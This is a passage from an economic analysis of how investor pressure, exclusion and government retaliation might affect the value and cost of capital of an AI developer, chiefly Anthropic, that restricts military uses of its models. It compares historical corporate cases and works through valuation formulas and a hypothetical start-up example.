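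This is close to what critics of stock market listings fear, but Etsy had loosened its best-known restriction before it listed. In 2013, it let sellers use outside manufacturers, although it had built its reputation on handmade goods. Sellers who could not keep up with orders had wanted the change, and venture capital investors already owned much of the company.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, in 2000, the sale agreement created an independent board with authority to protect the company's social mission. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. This was a refusal of lawful business, much like an AI company's use restriction. Several US states responded by selling their Unilever shares or bonds under laws against boycotts of Israel. In June 2022, Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to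 a local company that continued the sales, and the independent board sued.

The states sold too few shares to explain Unilever's decision through its cost of capital. New York's state pension fund, for example, sold about $111 million of shares, or 0.08% of a company worth roughly $140 billion. If selling 1% of a company lowers its price by 1%, a sale the size of New York's would raise the required return of a company like the one in the example by less than half a basis point. Unilever also faced lawsuits, political pressure in Israel and the United States, and criticism from shareholders about weak growth. A month before it sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business, it had agreed to give a board seat to Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund owned about 1.5% of the shares. Investors may therefore have influenced the decision by talking to managers rather than by raising Unilever's cost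 of capital.

Danone, a French food company, kept its legal status as a "mission-driven company" after investors pushed out its leader. This French status puts social and environmental goals in a company's articles of association, and more than 99% of the votes cast in June 2020 supported adopting it. Danone's shares then did worse than those of its main competitors. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership, and in March 2021 the board dismissed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the mission.

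In all three cases, investors attacked when the business was doing badly, which made a costly commitment easy to blame whether or not it had caused the trouble. This suggests that an AI developer's restrictions are most likely to be seriously challenged after a long fall in its share price, which Anthropic has not yet had. An activist would also find it much harder to replace Anthropic's board than Etsy's.

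### Studies of larger samples

These companies are famous because of their conflicts, so they probably make commitments look more fragile than they are. Few studies track what happens to social commitments when a company goes public or is sold, but two large comparisons come close.

*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) compared the emissions of listed and private companies in the United States. Independent private companies were less likely to pollute and to pay environmental penalties than similar listed companies. Private companies owned by investment firms, such as private equity funds, were no cleaner than listed ones. This fits the idea that outside investors care more about profit than founders and families do. But the study compares different companies instead of following the same ones as they go public, and owners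 who care about pollution may also be less likely to sell.

*Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' profit margins improved more, but their death rates and the proportion of poor patients they treated did not change measurably relative to the others. The law requires hospitals to treat emergencies, and state officials often attach conditions to the sale of a non-profit hospital. An AI developer's usage policy has no such legal protection, so its restrictions may be easier to abandon.

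## A numerical estimate for an AI company

Whether investors have much reason to press a company like Anthropic to drop its use restrictions depends on how much the restrictions cost them. No study has measured that cost directly, but the models and evidence on other companies allow a rough calculation.

The estimate again starts with a company worth 200, with a cash flow of 10 next year, growth of 5% and a required return of 10%. Anthropic has no such steady profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. The percentage changes in value are therefore a better guide than the amounts. At the offering valuation of $1.5 trillion, 1% of Anthropic is $15 billion.

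### Lost income

Anthropic's two-year Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Mathews's March figure of roughly 1% was higher because it counted the whole contract and Anthropic's revenue has more than doubled since then.

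If the contract was as profitable as the rest of the business and would have grown as fast, losing it lowers the example company's value by 0.15%, from 200 to 199.7. For Anthropic, that is about $2.2 billion. Even if military work were twice as profitable, the loss would be 0.3%. Rijo reports that Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers that each pay over $1 million a year. Winning or keeping 100 such customers because of the refusal would make up for the lost contract.

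Future military demand could be much larger. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that he had expected government business to reach multiple billions of dollars within five years (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). If that means $5 billion a year, it is about 2.6% of the $190–200 billion in 2028 revenue on which Anthropic's valuation depends (Euronext, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*). The whole amount could be at stake, because the Pentagon would not accept terms narrower than "all lawful uses."

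A high estimate might double this to about 5%, or about $10 billion a year, to allow for allied governments and faster growth in military AI. The example company's value would fall by 5%, to 190. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to consider this kind of loss by asking whether stronger safeguards could limit how Anthropic makes money from its best models. The required return stays at 10% in both the low and high cases.

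### Investors who refuse to hold the shares

Some investors might refuse to own an AI developer because it turned down military work. The two-group formula gives the extra return that the remaining investors would require. It needs four inputs besides e, the fraction of wealth that belongs to the investors who refuse:

- **Market premium: 5%.** Berk and van Binsbergen used 6%, which would raise every result by a fifth.
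- **Variance: four times the market's.** This means the shares are twice as volatile as the market.
- **Share of the market: 2%.** This is right if the US stock market is worth $75 trillion, compared with $50 trillion in 2021.
- **Correlation with other shares: 0.7.** About half of the variance is then specific to the company, as in Merton's example.

Anthropic's shares have traded for only about two weeks, which is too short a time to estimate their variance or correlation. If the shares are three times as volatile as the market, the results below more than double.

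The company's value is also uncertain. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, puts it at $1.3 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion at the offering price, although the share price had risen. The lower figure probably leaves out shares that staff have not yet received. Using it would reduce the results by 13%.

With these inputs, the formula becomes

extra return = 5% × 4 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.7²) × e/(1 − e) ≈ 0.204% × e/(1 − e)

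The table compares the result with two estimates based on less elastic demand. The first assumes that 90% of the remaining money is passive, the high case in Cheng and colleagues' model. The second assumes that the share price falls by 1% for every 1% of the company that investors sell.

| Share of wealth that excludes the company | Two-group formula | 90% of the rest is passive | Price falls 1% for each 1% sold |
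|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 basis points | 2 basis points | 5 basis points |
| 5% | 1 basis point | 11 basis points | 26 basis points |
| 20% | 5 basis points | 51 basis points | 125 basis points |
| 50% | 20 basis points | 204 basis points | – |

The 26 basis points come from a 5% fall in the example company's value, from 200 to 190. With the same expected cash flows, the required return rises from 10% to 10/190 + 5% = 10.26%. The estimates of how prices respond to sales come from much smaller trades, so the 125 basis point figure is very rough, and extending the method to half of all wealth would make little sense.

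Even 5% of a $75 trillion market is $3.75 trillion, slightly more than all sustainable funds worldwide held at the end of 2024. Few investors are known to have avoided Anthropic on principle, so 1% is a more realistic upper figure for now. That puts the extra return between 0.2 and 5 basis points.

Some investors may like the refusal. If investors who hold 5% of all wealth would accept a return 1 percentage point lower for that reason, the required return falls by 5 basis points, which is enough to cancel the effect in the most pessimistic column of the first row.

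The sin premium of 2.5–3.5% a year would suggest a far larger penalty, but exclusion probably explains only a small part of it.

### Government retaliation

Retaliation could cost far more than the contract itself. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of the government doing something that permanently removes 20% of the company's value. The expected loss is 0.05 × 20% = 1% a year, which has nearly the same effect as reducing growth from 5% to 4%. The company is then worth

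10 / (0.10 − 0.04) ≈ 167

or 17% less than before. An investor who buys at 167 earns about 11% in a year without retaliation and loses about 10% in a year with it, for an average of about 10%. The required return has not changed.

Raising money still becomes more expensive for the existing owners. A company with 100 shares that wants to raise 20 must now sell 12 new shares instead of 10. The Standard reports that Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that the government's actions would increase the cost of raising funds, and he may have meant this dilution.

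### How likely and how costly retaliation is

The 5% and the 20% are guesses. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the government punished Anthropic in early 2026, so retaliation may happen more often than once in twenty years. But this retaliation has probably cost Anthropic less than 20% of its value so far.

Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, said in his court filing that the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million, ended the prospect of another $100 million in revenue, and led one customer to pause a $15 million contract and another to halve a $10 million contract. Together these come to $300 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in March. The list covers only the first days of the dispute, and a court blocked much of the government's action later that month. A one-in-three chance each year of losing 3%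 of value would produce the same expected loss as a 5% chance of losing 20%.

In June, export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If the example company lost all its cash flow for a month and its customers then returned, its value would fall by only about 0.4%. A loss of 20% would require something more lasting, such as enforcement of Hegseth's original ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Amodei said the formal designation, by contrast, left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

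The figure of 167 also assumes that the threat lasts forever. If it ended with President Trump's term in January 2029, about two years from now, the company would be worth 196, a loss of only about 2%. But the appeals court's September ruling, if it stands, would let later administrations use the same law against other developers.

Some of the threat may come from Anthropic's public criticism rather than its refusal. Judge Lin found that the government had not shown it would have punished the refusal alone. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. If half of the expected loss is due to public criticism, the restrictions account for half a percentage point a year, and the company is worth 182.

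### When retaliation raises the required return

Retaliation raises the required return only to the extent that it coincides with losses on investors' other shares. If the chance of retaliation is p, the company loses a fraction L of its value, and the rest of the market does worse by a fraction M in the same year, the extra required return is roughly

extra return = δ × p × (1 − p) × L × M

Here δ is again risk aversion, the market premium divided by the market's variance. With a premium of 5% and the 15% market volatility that Berk and van Binsbergen used, δ is 0.05/0.15² ≈ 2.2. If the rest of the market does 5 percentage points worse whenever the government retaliates, the extra return is

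2.2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 basis points, roughly a tenth of the 1-point expected loss. If other shares do not react at all, the effect is under 1 basis point. It is not quite zero, because the company is itself 2% of the market.

A 5-point market reaction seems high for a dispute with one developer. It would be more plausible if the government turned against AI developers in general, but a single company's use restrictions would probably not cause that.

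### The channels compared

The table shows the results for the example company. The exclusion rows assume that investors with 5% of wealth refuse to hold the shares.

| Channel | Effect on value | Effect on required return | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income: the current contract | −0.15% | None | High |
| Lost income: 5% of future cash flow | −5% | None | Low |
| Exclusion: two-group formula | −0.2% | +1 basis point | Moderate |
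| Exclusion: inelastic demand | −5% | +26 basis points | Low |
| Retaliation: expected loss | −17% | None | Low |
| Retaliation: risk that investors cannot diversify away | −2% | +11 basis points | Very low |

Only the estimate for the current contract warrants high confidence, because the contract's maximum size is on record. The formula for exclusion is based on well-established theory but probably assumes too much elasticity.

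Combining the most pessimistic figure for every channel gives a value of 9.5 / (0.1037 − 0.04) ≈ 149, a quarter less than 200. The required return rises by 37 basis points. Without that rise the company would be worth 158, so the rise accounts for less than a fifth of the loss. Lost income and expected retaliation account for the rest.

Anthropic's November offering raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). An extra return of 37 basis points on that sum would cost the company about $300 million a year, or 0.4% of its annualised revenue. If investors holding 1% of wealth excluded the company and the wider market did not react, the extra return would be at most about 6 basis points, or less than $50 million a year.

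### Inputs that would change the ranking

Retaliation has the largest effect on value in the table, but future lost income would have a larger effect if each episode of retaliation cost less than about 5% of the company's value instead of 20%, or if the threat lasted only two years. Future lost income could also have the larger effect if the refused uses would have provided more than 17% of cash flow. That seems unlikely for a general-purpose developer with thousands of business customers, but not for one that sells mainly to governments.

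Exclusion would need to raise the required return by one percentage point to match the expected loss from retaliation. For that to happen under the two-group formula, investors with about 83% of all wealth would have to refuse the shares. If 90% of the remaining money is passive, about 33% would be enough. If the price falls by 1% for each 1% of the shares sold, 17% would be enough. The required percentage therefore depends more on how elastic demand is than on any other input to the formula.

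The ranking by required return is different. Exclusion with inelastic demand comes first at 26 basis points, and retaliation would overtake it only if the rest of the market did about 12 percentage points worse in each year of retaliation. If investors holding 1% of wealth excluded the company, though, 2.5 percentage points worse would be enough.

Retaliation matters more if the company grows faster. At 7.5% annual growth instead of 5%, the company would be worth 400, and the same yearly threat of retaliation would lower its value by 29%. Losing 5% of future cash flow would still lower its value by 5%. If exclusion lowered the price by 5%, the implied required return would rise by only 13 basis points, because a fast-growing company's value is more sensitive to that return.

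### A start-up with few possible funders

Anthropic has what Berk and van Binsbergen call "an ample supply of other investors". According to Fortune (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and the investment firm Coatue led its February funding round, and dozens of other major investors joined. A young company in a specialised field, by contrast, may have only a handful of possible funders.

Imagine a start-up that makes vision software for drones and refuses to let anyone use it to aim weapons. Ten venture capital funds of equal size know the field well enough to invest. If all ten take part, the company makes up 2% of their combined money. The part of its yearly return specific to the company has a volatility of 60%, or a variance of 0.36, and risk aversion is 2, as in Merton's example. The funds then require 2 × 0.36 × 0.02 = 1.44 percentage points a year for the concentrated risk. If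 a fraction e of them refuse to invest, the others must hold more, and the required return rises by

1.44 points × e/(1 − e)

For simplicity, the start-up has the same cash flow, growth and original required return as the larger company, although venture investors usually require much more than 10%.

| Funds that refuse | Rise in required return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.16 points | 194 |
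| 2 of 10 | 0.36 points | 187 |
| 5 of 10 | 1.44 points | 155 |
| 8 of 10 | 5.76 points | 93 |

Under the two-group formula, when half of the possible funders refuse to invest, the start-up's required return rises about seven times as much as the large company's. The true effect could be worse, because many funds limit how much they put into one company. If eight of the ten funds refuse, each of the remaining two would need to invest 10% of its money. If their limit is 5%, the start-up can raise only half of what it needs, whatever return it offers.

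A refusal can also take away much more of a start-up's income. If military customers would have provided 30% of the start-up's future cash flow, refusing them lowers its value from 200 to 140 with no change in the required return. Losing business from one nervous customer can be just as serious. The customer that cut its contract with Anthropic from $10 million to $5 million reduced Anthropic's revenue by less than 0.01% at the current rate. The same cut would cost a start-up with $20 million in sales a quarter of its revenue.

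A small company is less likely to attract the government's attention but would be less able to survive retaliation. A 1% yearly chance of losing 80% of its value is an expected loss of 0.8% of that value a year, which lowers the value to about 172. With these inputs, lost income is the largest cost for the start-up, followed by the refusal of half its funders and then retaliation.

Accepting military work can also raise a start-up's cost of capital, since some venture funds have rules against investing in weapons. If five of the ten funds had such a rule and the other five did not mind the start-up refusing military work, accepting it would raise the start-up's required return enough to reduce its value by 22%. The start-up would then do better to refuse the work unless military customers would add more than about 29% to its cash flow.
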